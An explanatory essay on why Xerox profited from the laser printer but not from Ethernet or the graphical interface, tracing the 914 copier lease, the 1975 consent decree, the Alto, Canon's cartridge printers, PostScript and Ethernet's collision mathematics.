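# Xerox PARC and why inventors often fail to profit from their breakthroughs

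## Xerox, its Palo Alto laboratory, and the difference between creating value and capturing it

Xerox, the American copier company, opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California in 1970. Over the next ten years, its researchers built the laser printer, which uses a beam of light to draw a page on a copier's drum. They also built Ethernet, which links the computers in a building over a shared cable, and the graphical interface, which lets a person work a computer by pointing at windows and menus on a screen. Offices still use descendants of all three.

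Xerox's earnings from PARC's inventions varied enormously. Profits from the laser printer alone repaid, with interest, everything Xerox had put into PARC in its first decade, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), which drew on interviews with the researchers. Xerox licensed Ethernet for $1,000 to its inventor, who was leaving the company. Xerox brought the graphical interface to its customers in 1981 with the Star, an office workstation, but Apple and later Microsoft turned the idea into a mass business.

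The usual explanation, that Xerox's executives did not understand what they owned, can be only part of the answer, because the company brought the laser printer to market in the same years and made large profits from it. A fuller explanation has to include what set the laser printer apart.

### Who gets the gain

An invention is a device or method that works, and it becomes an innovation when somebody brings it to market. PARC had a laser printer running by 1973, but it did not become an innovation until Xerox started selling one in 1977.

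There is a similar gap between creating value and capturing it. Value creation is the total gain that a new product brings to everyone, and value capture is the part of that gain that one party keeps. Suppose, for example, that a job now costs an office $100 a month, a new machine can do it for $40, and 1,000 offices want one. The total gain is $60 per office, or $60,000 a month. If the inventor is the only seller and charges $90 a month, the inventor keeps $50,000 and the offices keep $10,000.

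Now suppose that rivals copy the machine, at the same cost, and competition pushes the price down to $55. The offices keep $45,000 between them. That leaves $15,000 for the sellers, and if the inventor holds on to 400 of the 1,000 offices, it gets $6,000 and the imitators get $9,000. The machine is exactly as useful as it was before, but the inventor's part of the gain has dropped from 83% to 10%. Economists call the other 90% a spillover: gain that goes to customers, rivals or anyone else who did not pay for the research. If that research cost the inventor the equivalent of $8,000 a month, the inventor has lost money on something that left everybody else $54,000 a month better off. (A lower price would also attract new customers, which the sum ignores.)

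Creating value is therefore "necessary, but not sufficient" for profit, as the management scholars Chesbrough and Rosenbloom wrote in *The role of the business model in capturing value from innovation* (2002). They studied Xerox at length, and their explanation centres on the business model, a firm's account of who will pay for a technology, for what, through which channel and at what cost. How a firm charges helps determine how it, its customers and its suppliers divide the gain. A business model also has to cover complementary assets, the things an invention needs besides the idea, such as factories and sales channels. The economist David Teece built a theory around these assets in 1986.

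### The 914 and its lease

Xerox's original technology came from the physicist Chester Carlson, who in 1938 invented electrophotography, a way of printing images with static electricity and dry powder. *Antitrust and (Foreign) Innovation* (Mamrak, 2023) recounts that more than a dozen large firms turned him down. Haloid, a small maker of photographic equipment in Rochester, New York, took up the process in 1946 and spent more than its total earnings of the 1950s on developing an office copier, the Model 914. Haloid later renamed itself Xerox.

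The 914 made good copies on plain paper, but Haloid estimated that each machine would cost $2,000 to manufacture. A typical office copier sold for about $300, and its vendor made most of the money afterwards on special paper and supplies. The 914's cost per copy was no lower than that of the older machines. Haloid sought a marketing partner, but Kodak, General Electric and IBM all declined.

IBM relied on a study by the consultants Arthur D. Little, who concluded that the 914 "has no future in the office-copying-equipment market". Given their assumptions, they were right. The average copier of the time made 15 to 20 copies a day, 90% made fewer than 100, and the consultants took it for granted that Haloid would sell the machine outright, as everyone else did.

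Instead of relying on sales, Haloid began leasing the 914 copier in September 1959. The rent was $95 a month, which covered the first 2,000 copies, and each copy after that cost 4 cents. Haloid serviced and repaired the machines, and customers could cancel on 15 days' notice.

This was a large gamble. In a month of twenty working days, 100 copies a day comes to 2,000, so if copying habits had stayed the same, nine offices in ten would have stayed within the allowance and paid only the $95 rent. Haloid would then have needed 21 months of rent to recover the cost of building each machine. But people copied far more once they had a 914 nearby. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that users averaged 2,000 copies a day, or 40,000 a month. The 4-cent charge applied to 38,000 of those, which brought the monthly bill to about $1,615 including rent. At that rate, a machine earned back its manufacturing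 cost in under six weeks, before selling and servicing expenses. Revenue grew by about 41% a year, from $30 million to $2.5 billion by 1972.

This story warrants a little caution, since it is a single case and people tell it because the bet succeeded. Even the most optimistic forecasts of Haloid's president, Joe Wilson, fell far short of the hundredfold increase in office copying. Still, the story shows that the same machine could look worthless or superb depending on how its owner planned to charge for it.

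The lease also shaped what kind of company Xerox became. Because it rented out complicated machines and promised to keep them running, Xerox built up large forces of its own salespeople and technicians to serve big companies and government offices. It also did its own research, built most of its own products, financed its customers and made paper. Xerox earned money on each copy, so it wanted fast machines that never stopped. A later chief executive described a slow copier as "money plucked out of our pocket". Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that this way of earning became a filter through which managers judged every later technology. A high-speed laser printer passes easily because it prints a great many pages, whereas a personal computer earns nothing per page.

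### The end of the copier monopoly

For more than a decade, the gain from plain-paper copying was divided much as in the sole-seller example above. Xerox held over 2,000 patents and refused to license them to any maker of plain-paper copiers. When IBM entered the market in 1970, Xerox sued it for infringement, and it did the same to Litton Industries in 1972. Late that year the Federal Trade Commission, which helps enforce American competition law, accused Xerox of monopolising the market. Xerox then had about 95% of it.

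The two sides settled in 1975 with a consent decree, a negotiated order that binds the company without an admission of guilt. Xerox had to license all its copier patents, including foreign ones, to anyone who asked. Each firm got its first three licences free, and after that Xerox could charge royalties of at most 1.5% of the licensee's revenues. The order also covered patents Xerox would receive up to 1981 and required the company to drop its infringement suits.

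As competitors entered the market, the price of plain-paper copiers fell by more than 30% between 1972 and 1977, and Xerox's share of net new installations fell from nearly 100% to under 20%. The 1975 decree can't account for all of this, since IBM and Litton had already entered and the price figures start three years earlier. Mamrak tries to isolate the decree's effect by comparing closely related fields of technology, some with many newly licensable Xerox patents and some with few or none. After 1975, other firms' patenting rose faster in the fields with more of these patents, by about 160 applications a year in total. That is only 1.4% of patenting in the affected fields, but those fields cover much more than copiers, so the effect on copiers alone was probably larger.

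Almost all of the increase came from Japanese companies, particularly established ones that already knew the technology. Mamrak finds no clear effect for American firms. The Japanese entrants built small, cheap desktop copiers for offices that made few copies. Xerox, which was paid by the copy, had little reason to develop such machines. Customers gained from the lower prices, and Xerox was now one of more than a dozen sellers.

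PARC's inventions became ready for sale at about the same time that the business funding them came under attack and lawsuits were taking up Xerox executives' time.

### A laboratory for "the architecture of information"

The laboratory grew out of a worry about Xerox's copier revenue, which was still growing in the late 1960s, but more slowly. Peter McColough, who had run sales and marketing for the 914 copier and became chief executive in 1968, wanted the company to move into computing. In 1969 Xerox bought a computer maker, Scientific Data Systems, for about a billion dollars, but it shut the business down in 1975. McColough told Wall Street analysts that Xerox would develop "the architecture of information", though his speechwriter later admitted that neither of them had a specific definition in mind.

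Jack Goldman, the head of research, gave IEEE Spectrum a more practical reason for PARC: a company now in the computer business had better have a computer laboratory. Goldman asked a friend, the physicist George Pake, to run it. Pake brought in Robert Taylor, who had directed computing research at ARPA, the American military's research agency. Taylor had funded or worked with many of the country's best computer scientists, which gave PARC a big advantage in recruiting. Nine of the first twenty or so employees came from the Berkeley Computer Corporation, a small and failing computer maker. Alan Kay, who wanted to build a portable computer that children could use, came from Stanford.

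PARC's researchers had a great deal of freedom. Xerox did not tie their work to its existing products, and in the Computer Science Laboratory, one of three that made up PARC, managers did not assign projects. A researcher with an idea had to talk colleagues into helping. Thacker, who led the design of PARC's best-known computer, describes this in his history *Personal Distributed Computing* as a continuous form of peer review, in which dull projects died out because they didn't attract help.

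The founders also took what Kay called a blood oath, to "never do a system that wasn't engineered for 100 users". A programming language had to be good enough for 100 people to write programs in it without constant help. If they designed a personal computer, the laboratory had to be able to build 100 of them. They reasoned that designers learn very little about whether an idea is any good from a toy version of a system, so they should build the real thing and depend on it for their daily work.

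This was an excellent research method, and it partly explains why PARC's inventions worked so well when other companies took them up. But it tested only whether a system was useful to computer scientists who got it free, not who would buy it or at what price. Until 1976 Xerox also had no organisation for turning PARC's prototypes into products, and the researchers said they had assumed that somebody would come along and do it. Kay recalled that Xerox had promised ten years of money but had never promised products.

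### The Alto

The three inventions came together in the Alto, a computer named after Palo Alto. In September 1972 two PARC researchers, Butler Lampson and Chuck Thacker, asked Kay whether he had any money and offered to build him a computer with the roughly $250,000 he had. A Xerox executive had insisted that a major hardware system would take 18 months, and Thacker bet that it could be done in three. Work started that November, and the first prototype was running the following April.

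The Alto was built so quickly because it was simple. Most computers of the period had separate control circuits for the disk, the screen and other devices. The Alto gave most of that work to its one processor, which switched among sixteen tasks in a fixed order of priority. Every few microseconds it could switch to the most urgent task that was waiting, such as sending data to the screen or receiving it from the network. The user's program had the lowest priority and ran only when no other task needed the processor. This kept the circuits few and cheap but slowed the user's program. Thacker writes that its instructions took about three times as long when the display was on.

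The designers accepted that cost because they cared about the display above everything else. They wanted the screen to behave like a sheet of paper, on which a person can put any mark anywhere, and they knew of only one technique that came close: a bitmap, which stores the image as one memory location for each dot on the screen. Bitmaps devour memory. Thacker, McCreight and colleagues (1979), in *Alto*, reckoned that matching good print in black and white would take 25 to 100 million bits a page. They settled for roughly 70 dots to the inch, which gave 808 lines of 608 dots:

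608 × 808 = 491,264 bits

The standard Alto had 65,536 16-bit words of memory, or 1,048,576 bits. The picture on the screen took up 47% of that memory, and showing it used about 60% of the machine's cycles. The text editor could not fit in memory alongside a full bitmap, so its programmers saved space by storing nothing for the blank margins and the gaps between lines.

In 1973 this was an extravagant way to use a computer. The first Alto cost Xerox $12,000, and the Computer History Museum's *Xerox Alto* suggests that a commercial version might have sold for $40,000. The design made sense only as a bet that memory would become cheap, which it did faster than the designers had expected. Thacker later called the machine's limited room for extra memory "a fairly serious error".

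Lampson (1972) argued in *Why Alto*, a memo to colleagues, for making 10 to 30 Altos. By the end of 1976, about 200 were in daily use. The graphical interface was drawn on the Alto's bitmap, Ethernet carried files and messages between Altos, and PARC's first laser printer printed pages sent from Altos over the network. The interface, Ethernet and the laser printer were parts of a single system, so it is hard to attribute the difference in what Xerox earned from them to the quality of the engineering.

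People who study AI have raised the same question about AI systems. A large population of capable systems might produce good ideas faster than PARC or any other laboratory ever did, but still lack the factories, customers and legal rights that turn ideas into money or influence. Their power would depend partly on how hard those assets are to get.

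## Laser printing, 1971–1985: the invention Xerox profited from, and the desktop market it lost

A laser printer is mostly a copier. In a copier, lamps light the original page and a lens projects its image onto a drum. Gary Starkweather, an optics engineer at Xerox, kept the drum, toner and paper feed, but replaced the lamps and lens with a computer-controlled laser beam. Xerox already knew how to build, sell and repair the rest of the machine, which largely explains why it made money from this invention. It also helps explain why Xerox missed the later market for small, cheap printers.

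### How a laser printer works

To print a page, the computer first sends the printer a list of characters, with the typeface, size and position of each. This takes very little data, since a full page of typing has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at 8 bits each, plus a little more for the layout.

The printer has to turn that list into dots, because all a laser beam can do is mark a spot or leave it alone. At 300 dots per inch, a letter-size page contains

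(8.5 × 300) × (11 × 300) = 2,550 × 3,300 = 8,415,000 dots

At one bit per dot, the bitmap takes up about a megabyte, which is roughly 350 times as much data as the list of characters and eight times the memory of a standard Alto.

A modulator in the laser's path then switches the beam on and off for each dot. The practical choice, according to *Birth of the laser print* (Starkweather, 1997), is a modulator that sends sound waves through a small block of glass. The waves compress the glass in a regular pattern, which bends the light onto a different path. A barrier blocks one of the two paths, so turning the sound on and off turns the beam on and off.

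Next, the beam strikes a spinning wheel with flat mirrors around its rim. As each mirror turns past, it sweeps the beam once across the drum. The drum also rotates slightly, so the next mirror draws the next line. Starkweather's early design had 24 mirrors and turned 12,500 times a minute, which gives 5,000 lines a second.

The printer first gives the drum a static charge. The drum's coating holds this charge in the dark and loses it wherever light lands, so the laser beam leaves an invisible image of the page. Toner, a fine black powder, clings to the parts of the image that should be black. The drum then transfers the toner to paper, and heat melts it into place.

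The drum and paper can't pause once a sheet is moving, so the electronics must deliver each dot on time. Xerox's first commercial model printed two pages a second, which required an average of 16.8 million dots a second. The peak rate was higher because the beam spent part of each sweep off the edge of the page.

In 1972, memory was too expensive for the easy solution of storing a whole page and then reading it out. Ron Rider, a physicist who joined PARC that summer, had to find another way, which he describes in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Ronald Rider* (2023). PARC's prototype printed one page a second at 500 dots per inch, or about 23 million dots a page. Rider's character generator, a rack of electronics that turned text into dots, could store only two lines of dots, about 11,000 bits. While the laser drew one line, the circuits filled the other.

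This left less than a quarter of a millisecond to build each line. The copier fed its paper sideways, so each sweep of the beam crossed every row of text on the page, and the generator had to fetch a thin slice of a letter from each row. Butler Lampson, one of the Alto's designers, worked out how to sort the characters in the order the beam would reach them. He also found a way to compress the typefaces to about a quarter of their size. The finished generator needed 2,000 to 3,000 chips, roughly a thousand of them to store typefaces.

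It could print 50,000 characters on a page, and PARC's researchers shrank their type until it failed. Pictures were harder because the generator treated them as collections of special characters, and a complicated drawing could use up the space for patterns. Most of these techniques were ways to save memory. When Xerox designed its commercial printer a few years later, memory cost a quarter to half as much, so the engineers stored the typefaces uncompressed and left out several stages of circuitry.

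### Starkweather's manager says no

Starkweather started on this problem in the mid-1960s at Xerox's research laboratory in Webster, New York. His assignment was to improve Long Distance Xerography, an early fax machine that scanned documents with light from a cathode ray tube, the kind used in old televisions. The tube was too dim for the machine to scan any faster. He calculated that a laser would be about ten thousand times brighter.

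Starkweather's manager thought this was a terrible idea and refused to pay for parts. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Gary Starkweather* (2010), he recalls building a scanner from a bent piece of shiny aluminium and an oatmeal can. A sympathetic colleague lent him a technician, Bob Kowalski, for a couple of afternoons a week, and they worked behind a curtain. Starkweather then realised that he didn't need to scan a document, because a computer could create the image. When he took this improvement to his manager, the manager threatened to lay off Starkweather's staff unless he stopped.

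This is Starkweather's account, and the manager had some reason for doubt. Early lasers lasted about 200 hours. The mirrors seemed an even bigger problem, because each had to point the beam to within about one arc second, or 1/3,600 of a degree, to keep the lines on the page from wandering up and down. In different interviews, Starkweather has put the price of a mirror wheel that accurate at between $10,000 and $20,000, which was too expensive for any office product.

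He solved the problem with a cylinder lens, which bends light in one direction only. If a badly angled mirror sent the beam slightly too high or too low, the lens brought it back to the right line without affecting its side-to-side sweep, so cheap mirrors were good enough. He ordered the lens by mail for $5 or $10 (accounts again differ) and could hardly believe it when it worked.

Other objections turned out to be wrong. Xerox's experts predicted that toner would not stick to such small spots and that each flash of light would be too short to affect the drum. To be on the safe side, PARC later bought a 500-milliwatt laser, and three milliwatts proved to be plenty. There was also a commercial objection. Xerox had built 700 of an older computer printer, which used a spinning glass drum with the characters on it, and a laser printer threatened to make them obsolete. (Customers kept the old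 machines anyway, according to Starkweather.)

In 1970 Starkweather read in the company newspaper that Xerox was opening a laboratory in Palo Alto. PARC's recruits were planning computers with bitmapped screens, and they had no good way to print what was on them. They wanted Starkweather but couldn't transfer him themselves, and his manager forbade the move. Starkweather went over his manager's head to George White, a senior vice president, and told him that the laser printer was going either to Palo Alto or to another company. White approved the transfer, and Starkweather moved in January 1971.

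Starkweather was also lucky. The only affordable, reliable lasers gave red light, while Xerox's drums responded to blue. Just before he left, the engineers of a new copier, the 7000, discovered that a design error in its optics blurred the image. They fixed this by narrowing the slit that let light through, which required a far more sensitive drum. The only one available happened to respond to red, so Xerox began mass-producing the drum Starkweather needed.

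### EARS, a lost contract and a contest

Starkweather's first printer, built into a 7000, made marks on paper in late 1971. Rider's character generator followed in 1973. PARC then combined four of its projects into one system called EARS, for Ethernet, Alto, research character generator and scanning laser output terminal. For a while the computer scientists and the printer were in buildings about a kilometre apart, so another laser beam carried the data between them through the open air.

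According to Starkweather, EARS printed four million pages over the next year and a half. At a page a second, that would take about 46 days of continuous printing, which is believable for a machine that a whole laboratory shared. This use also gave Xerox some evidence about the printer's reliability, which it had lacked when the first potential customer appeared.

That customer was the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in California, which asked for bids on five laser printers in 1972. Jack Goldman, Xerox's head of research, wanted to bid, but an executive with a background in accounting and finance refused. IEEE Spectrum reports that Xerox stood to lose $150,000 over the life of the contract if the printers broke down as often as copiers did. Early evidence suggested that printing caused much less wear than copying. Even at that failure rate, Xerox would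 have lost about half the eventual price of one of its laser printers, and a demanding customer would have been using five of its machines.

By 1974 a Xerox committee was choosing what kind of computer printer to make, and it was leaning towards a rival project that drew characters on a cathode ray tube. Goldman borrowed a company plane on a Monday night and took the vice presidents for planning and marketing to Palo Alto, where they saw the laser printer working. He had them back for a meeting on Wednesday morning.

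Starkweather told the Computer History Museum about a more formal contest. When headquarters asked him how to compare three competing designs, he proposed that each team print the same five documents, including graph paper and text in several sizes. He knew the tube would struggle with the sharp corners on graph paper. He defended the test as a fair sample of what customers would want to print, but admitted that he had chosen one only his design could pass. Both stories come from people on the winning side. In both, the executives chose the laser after seeing it print, and it took a head of research with access to the company jet to arrange this.

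After the decision, a product was slow to arrive. Goldman wanted to sell printers based on the 7000, which PARC had already shown to work. A group at PARC built such printers on a small scale. It bought used 7000s from the copier division, fitted them with laser heads and returned the leftover optics for credit. Thompson counts about 35 of these machines, known as Dovers, in *Development of the First Laser Printer, 1971-1976*, written for the engineering society IEEE. They went to Xerox offices and universities. Management insisted on basing the commercial product on the newer and faster 9200 copier.

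This choice doubled the speed but created new problems. The 9200 had a belt instead of a drum, and because the belt responded to blue light, engineers had to use a helium-cadmium laser, which was large, hot and short-lived, and run a project to stabilise it. They split the beam to draw two lines at once, which let the mirror wheel turn more slowly. They also lowered the resolution from 500 dots per inch to 300 to keep the data rate manageable. The printer, called the 9700, went on sale in mid-1977.

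IBM developed its own laser printer, the 3800, over the same years and released it before Xerox released the 9700. But IBM designed the 3800 to replace the printers that printed reports from large computers. It used continuous folded paper, and its print was much coarser than the 9700's. The 9700 produced separate sheets that looked like ordinary office documents.

### What the 9700 reused, and what it earned

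The 9700 used the body of the 9200, so Xerox already had factories making most of the parts and technicians who knew how to fix them. The company's salespeople already called on the likely customers. Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation* names manufacturing, marketing and after-sales support as the complementary assets that are almost always needed, and Xerox had all three.

Unlike most of PARC's inventions, the 9700 also had a group elsewhere in the company that wanted it. While Rider was designing his character generator, a product team had already decided to build a computer printer, so PARC made two generators. The team sent an engineer from Pasadena, who corrected the second as Rider found mistakes in the first, so that both worked at about the same time. The 9700 used a simplified version that accepted the same commands. Starkweather spent two years helping the 9700's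 engineers in Dallas. Bob Sproull, a former colleague who interviewed Rider for the Computer History Museum, suggests another reason for the company's interest, which is that many Xerox managers had come from IBM and assumed that any business IBM was in must be a good one.

Xerox's 5700 laser printer did poorly, however, despite the company's existing factories and sales force. Rider left PARC for product development in 1977, and his new group built three more prototypes, which printed about 20, 50 and 120 pages a minute. The group recommended either the slowest or the fastest. Xerox chose the middle one and sold it as the 5700, on a copier engine too flimsy for the volume of work that computers sent it.

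The 9700's earnings are harder to establish than its reputation suggests. The Wall Street Journal's *Gary Starkweather Invented a Laser Printer at Xerox* (2020) has the most specific figures: a launch price of $295,000, and revenue that came to more than $1 billion a year. The other numbers are mostly recollections or round totals:

| Source | Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rider, to the Computer History Museum | The 9700 "easily made a billion dollars" | The period, and whether this is revenue or profit |
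| Thompson | Laser printing made "billions of dollars" for Xerox | The period and any accounts |
| IEEE Spectrum | Profits repaid PARC's first decade, with interest | The profits and PARC's costs |

Starkweather said in an interview Xerox published for the 9700's fortieth anniversary that planners had expected to sell 600 of the printers and that the company sold more than 10,000. At the launch price, 10,000 machines would have brought in $2.95 billion over the life of the product. Xerox would have had to sell about 3,400 in a single year to make $1 billion from sales alone, so the Journal's annual figure probably includes rent, servicing and supplies, and perhaps later models.

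PARC started with perhaps 20 people and had about 350 by 1985. Even if it had employed 350 people throughout its first decade, at $100,000 each per year in salary, equipment and overheads (a generous assumption for the 1970s), it would have cost $350 million. A 12% profit margin on $2.95 billion would have covered that. These figures are rough and far from audited accounts, but they make the popular claim that the laser printer paid for PARC quite plausible.

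### The small printer

After the 9700 came out, Starkweather and his colleagues built a working laser printer on the 3100, one of Xerox's small copiers. The marketing and product planning staff turned it down because they couldn't see how it would make money. In an account he gave to Xerox, Starkweather said the company did not recognise until 1980 that the profit could come from paper and toner. By then, other firms were bringing small printers to market.

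The planners had a reasonable case. A small printer would produce few pages, but a technician's visit would cost about as much as for a machine that produced thousands. Xerox might well have lost money on the small printer if it had sold it the same way as the big one.

Canon, the Japanese camera and copier maker, removed much of that cost. Its CX engine, the working core of a small laser printer, put the drum and toner in a single cartridge. When the drum wore out or the toner ran out, an office worker could replace the cartridge in a minute. The printer no longer needed a large service force, and every new cartridge was another sale. Canon also sold the engine to other companies, which added their own electronics and sold the printers under their own names.

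Hewlett-Packard used the CX in its LaserJet, launched in 1984 for $3,495. The LaserJet printed eight pages a minute, a fifteenth of the 9700's speed, for about an eighty-fourth of its launch price. Both printed at 300 dots per inch. Hewlett-Packard sold the LaserJet through computer dealers. Xerox's direct sales force was little advantage in this market, because sending salespeople to corporate headquarters was an expensive way to sell a $3,495 machine.

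Memory was still a constraint. A full page of dots takes about a megabyte, and the first LaserJet had 128 kilobytes, an eighth of that. It could print a page of text by fetching letters from its stored typefaces, much as EARS had done, but it couldn't print a full-page picture at its best resolution. To do that, a desktop printer needed more memory and a better way for a computer to describe a page.

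### Interpress, PostScript and Adobe

A page-description language is a set of commands that describe what belongs on a page without specifying which dots to print. For example, a program might specify a capital A, 12 points (a sixth of an inch) high and one inch from the left edge. A printer with 300 dots per inch has to draw that letter 50 dots high, while a typesetting machine with 1,200 dots per inch has to draw it 200 dots high. In a language such as PostScript, the letter is an outline made of lines and curves, and software inside each printer works out the dots. The same file therefore prints on both machines and looks sharper on the one with more dots per inch.

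Such a language saves word processor developers from having to support every printer separately. Developers and printer makers each add support for the language once, and it becomes more useful to everyone as more companies adopt it.

Xerox had its own page description language, called Interpress. John Warnock, who had joined PARC in 1978 from a computer graphics company, was one of its designers. The designers were scattered from California to Pennsylvania and did nearly all the work by electronic mail, meeting in one room only twice. Interpress let Xerox workstations print on Xerox printers, and Xerox treated it as a proprietary part of that system.

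Warnock and his manager, Chuck Geschke, wanted to publish Interpress, Xerox's page-description language, so that other companies could use it. They argued about this for more than a year with Robert Adams, the head of Xerox's printing division. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom report that Adams could not see how Xerox would make money by giving the technology away. Geschke recalled that Xerox wanted an industry standard but "wanted to control everything at the same time". He and Warnock left to found Adobe.

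Accounts differ on when John Warnock and Charles Geschke left Xerox. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom give 1983, and IEEE Spectrum says only that both had gone by June 1984. Adobe, which they founded, dates its start to December 1982, so late 1982 is more likely.

Adobe's founders first planned to supply complete publishing systems, with computers, printers and software, much as Xerox would have done. That would have required a sales force and a field service network, and it would have put a tiny company up against several others with the same idea. Gordon Bell, a computer designer who had taught Geschke, advised them not to build the whole system. Steve Jobs of Apple told them he didn't want their hardware and asked to buy just the software. They refused, but agreed when he came back and asked for a licence.

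Because Adobe licensed PostScript, it did not have to be good at making or selling printers. Apple and the other licensees paid for the factories and found the customers, while Adobe supplied the software and typefaces. PostScript was expensive to write, but Adobe could then supply it to each additional printer maker for very little extra cost. As more programs and printers came to depend on PostScript, switching to anything else became expensive for customers.

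Apple took on much of the early risk. It invested about $2.5 million in Adobe before PostScript had appeared in any product, and it built its own printer, the LaserWriter, around the language. The LaserWriter came out in 1985 with the same Canon engine as the LaserJet. It had 1.5 megabytes of memory, enough for a full page of dots, and a processor to run PostScript. It cost $6,995, twice the price of a LaserJet and nearly three times the original price of the Macintosh. Several Macintoshes could share one printer over a simple network, as the Altos had shared EARS, which made the price easier to accept.

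With page-layout software such as Aldus's PageMaker, also released in 1985, a small office could design and print its own newsletters and brochures. Canon made money from the engines and cartridges in both printers, Apple and Hewlett-Packard from the finished machines, and Adobe from licence fees. Xerox kept a profitable business in large printers.

By June 2000 the stock market valued Adobe at more than $15 billion and Xerox at roughly $13 billion. These figures are not a very good measure of what Xerox gave up with Interpress, because technology shares were near the top of a boom and Adobe had long since added other products, including the image editor Photoshop.

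Xerox also might not have made much from PostScript even if it had kept Warnock and Geschke. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom concede that Adams may have been partly right, because an open language might never have been profitable under Xerox's business model. Adobe made no printers, so it gained whenever any company sold one that used PostScript. Many of those sales would have been made by competitors of Adams's division.

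## Ethernet, 1973–2010: a licence for $1,000 and an open standard

Xerox had refused to publish and license Interpress, but it published the Ethernet specification and licensed the patents to other companies, including competitors, for a single payment of $1,000. Ethernet became the usual way to connect office computers, and one of the companies that grew rich on it was 3Com, founded by Ethernet's main inventor after he left Xerox. Xerox had reasons for the low price, although people often call it a blunder. A higher price might have left Xerox with patents on a network that few companies used.

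### Many computers on one cable

In 1972 PARC's researchers were planning a computer for every desk, and those computers had to connect to the laser printer and to one another. The laboratory gave the job of connecting them to Robert Metcalfe, its networking specialist. Metcalfe wanted a single cable along the corridor that any computer could tap into, with no machine controlling it. The obvious method, running a separate cable from each computer to a central room, produced bad tangles, and a fault in the central machine could cut everybody off.

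A shared cable can carry only one message at a time. If two computers send at once, their signals mix and neither message is readable, so the computers have to coordinate when each one sends.

Metcalfe took much of the answer from ALOHA, a radio network at the University of Hawaii. Terminals across the islands sent data to a central computer on one shared channel. Each terminal transmitted whenever it had data. If two transmissions overlapped, no acknowledgement came back, and each terminal waited for a random time before trying again, which made a second collision unlikely. This worked, but the channel carried useful data at most about 17% of the time.

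Harvard had just rejected Metcalfe's doctoral thesis as too light on theory when he came across a paper on ALOHA, as he recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert Metcalfe* (2006). The paper's mathematics assumed an infinite number of users who kept typing whether or not the network responded. Metcalfe reworked it for a limited number who stopped and waited, and got nearly the same 17%. But he noticed that the original model left out the average length of the random wait. Waits that were too short jammed the channel as soon as traffic picked up, and waits that were too long left it idle. The best length depended on how many others were trying to send, information no terminal had.

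On an Ethernet, each computer estimates this from its own collisions:

1. The computer listens to the cable. If a packet (a short block of data, labelled with its sender and recipient) is going past, it waits for the end.
2. When the cable is quiet, it starts to send, and compares the signal on the cable with the one it is putting there.
3. If the two differ, another computer has started at almost the same moment. Both stop, after briefly jamming the cable so that every sender involved notices the collision.
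4. Each waits for a random time and tries again. With every further collision on the same packet, the average wait doubles.

ALOHA's terminals did not check whether the channel was free before transmitting, and they kept sending a transmission to the end even if a collision had damaged it. On an Ethernet, a collision can happen only during the few microseconds a signal takes to cross the cable. After that, every other computer detects the packet and waits.

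Ethernet packets can get lost, so software at each end has to check for missing packets and send them again. David Boggs, the Stanford graduate student who built the first Ethernet with Metcalfe, was a radio amateur. Bert Sutherland, a PARC manager, told IEEE Spectrum that this experience greatly influenced the design, because radio operators are used to asking each other to repeat garbled messages.

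Metcalfe and Boggs chose much of the hardware for convenience. They used coaxial cable because cable television installers already had a tap that could pierce it without cutting it. Their circuit card had no room for a clock, so they used the Alto's, which ticked every 170 nanoseconds. Each bit took two ticks, which gave a speed of 2.94 million bits a second. At that speed, the 24,000 bits in a page of typing took about eight thousandths of a second to reach the printer. At ALOHA's 4,800 bits a second, they would have taken five seconds, which was too slow for a printer that printed a page every second.

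Metcalfe named the network in a May 1973 memo. Alan Kay credited Chuck Thacker with the first idea, a remark that coaxial cable is "nothing but captive ether". Kay said that Metcalfe and Boggs then sweated for a year to make it work. The patent lists Metcalfe, Boggs, Butler Lampson and Thacker.

### How much capacity the collisions waste

Bob Bachrach, a physicist at PARC, wrote in a memo that analysis would show Metcalfe's system to be a failure. In *Ethernet* (1976), Metcalfe and Boggs analysed a very demanding case, in which a fixed number of computers always have another packet ready to send.

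They divide the time between packets into slots. A slot is the longest a sender might need to detect a collision, which they set at 16 microseconds. If Q computers are waiting, the best each can do is to send in any given slot with probability 1/Q. A packet gets through when exactly one computer sends. Any of the Q computers could be the one, with probability 1/Q, while the other Q − 1 hold back, so the chance of success in a slot is

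A = Q × (1/Q) × (1 − 1/Q)^(Q−1) = (1 − 1/Q)^(Q−1)

The average number of slots lost before a success is

W = (1 − A) / A

If a packet has P bits, the cable carries C bits a second and a slot lasts T seconds, the part of the time spent on good packets is

E = (P/C) / (P/C + W × T)

When 256 computers are waiting to send on a cable that carries 3 million bits a second, the probability A that exactly one of them transmits in a given slot is (255/256)^255, or 0.3686. The average wait W before a successful slot is 0.6314 / 0.3686, or 1.713 slots. Each slot lasts 16 microseconds, so the computers lose an average of 27.4 microseconds before each 4,096-bit packet, which takes 1,365.3 microseconds to send.

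E = 1,365.3 / (1,365.3 + 27.4) = 0.9803

This agrees with the paper's table to all four decimal places. When 256 computers try to send continuously, collisions and empty slots waste less than 2% of the cable's capacity. Each computer gets about 11,500 bits a second, nearly forty times the speed of the terminals PARC then used.

Adding computers makes so little difference because A never drops below about 0.368, however large Q becomes. Packet length matters far more. A 48-bit packet takes only 16 microseconds to send, and when 256 computers send packets that short, efficiency falls to 37%.

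The model favours Ethernet by assuming that each computer has a count of the others waiting, when real computers had to estimate that number from their collisions. Metcalfe and Boggs also left out the capacity used by addresses and acknowledgements. But they expected ordinary traffic to be much lighter than anything in their table, and by the time they published, they had run an Ethernet with 100 computers on a kilometre of cable.

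### The alliance with Digital and Intel

Metcalfe moved to the Xerox division that was supposed to turn PARC's work into products. He found progress very slow, for which he partly blamed himself, and left in January 1979. The next month he was consulting for Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers. Gordon Bell, Digital's chief designer, asked him for a network that avoided Xerox's patents. Metcalfe was uncomfortable with this, and one of the two suggested asking Xerox to cooperate, though neither remembers which of them it was.

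Both companies stood to gain. Digital had made networking central to its plans for its VAX computers. Xerox used many Digital machines and wanted to connect its printers and workstations to them. Metcalfe then brought in Intel after hearing that it was looking for something to make with its new chip-making process.

David Liddle, who ran the Xerox side, recalled in History of Computer Communications' *Robert Metcalfe and the Founding of 3Com* that he "didn't want any proprietary network." He also wanted to counter competitors who were telling customers that Ethernet was expensive and always would be. For that, he wanted a chip maker to promise cheap parts and a company like Digital, known for inexpensive equipment, to use them.

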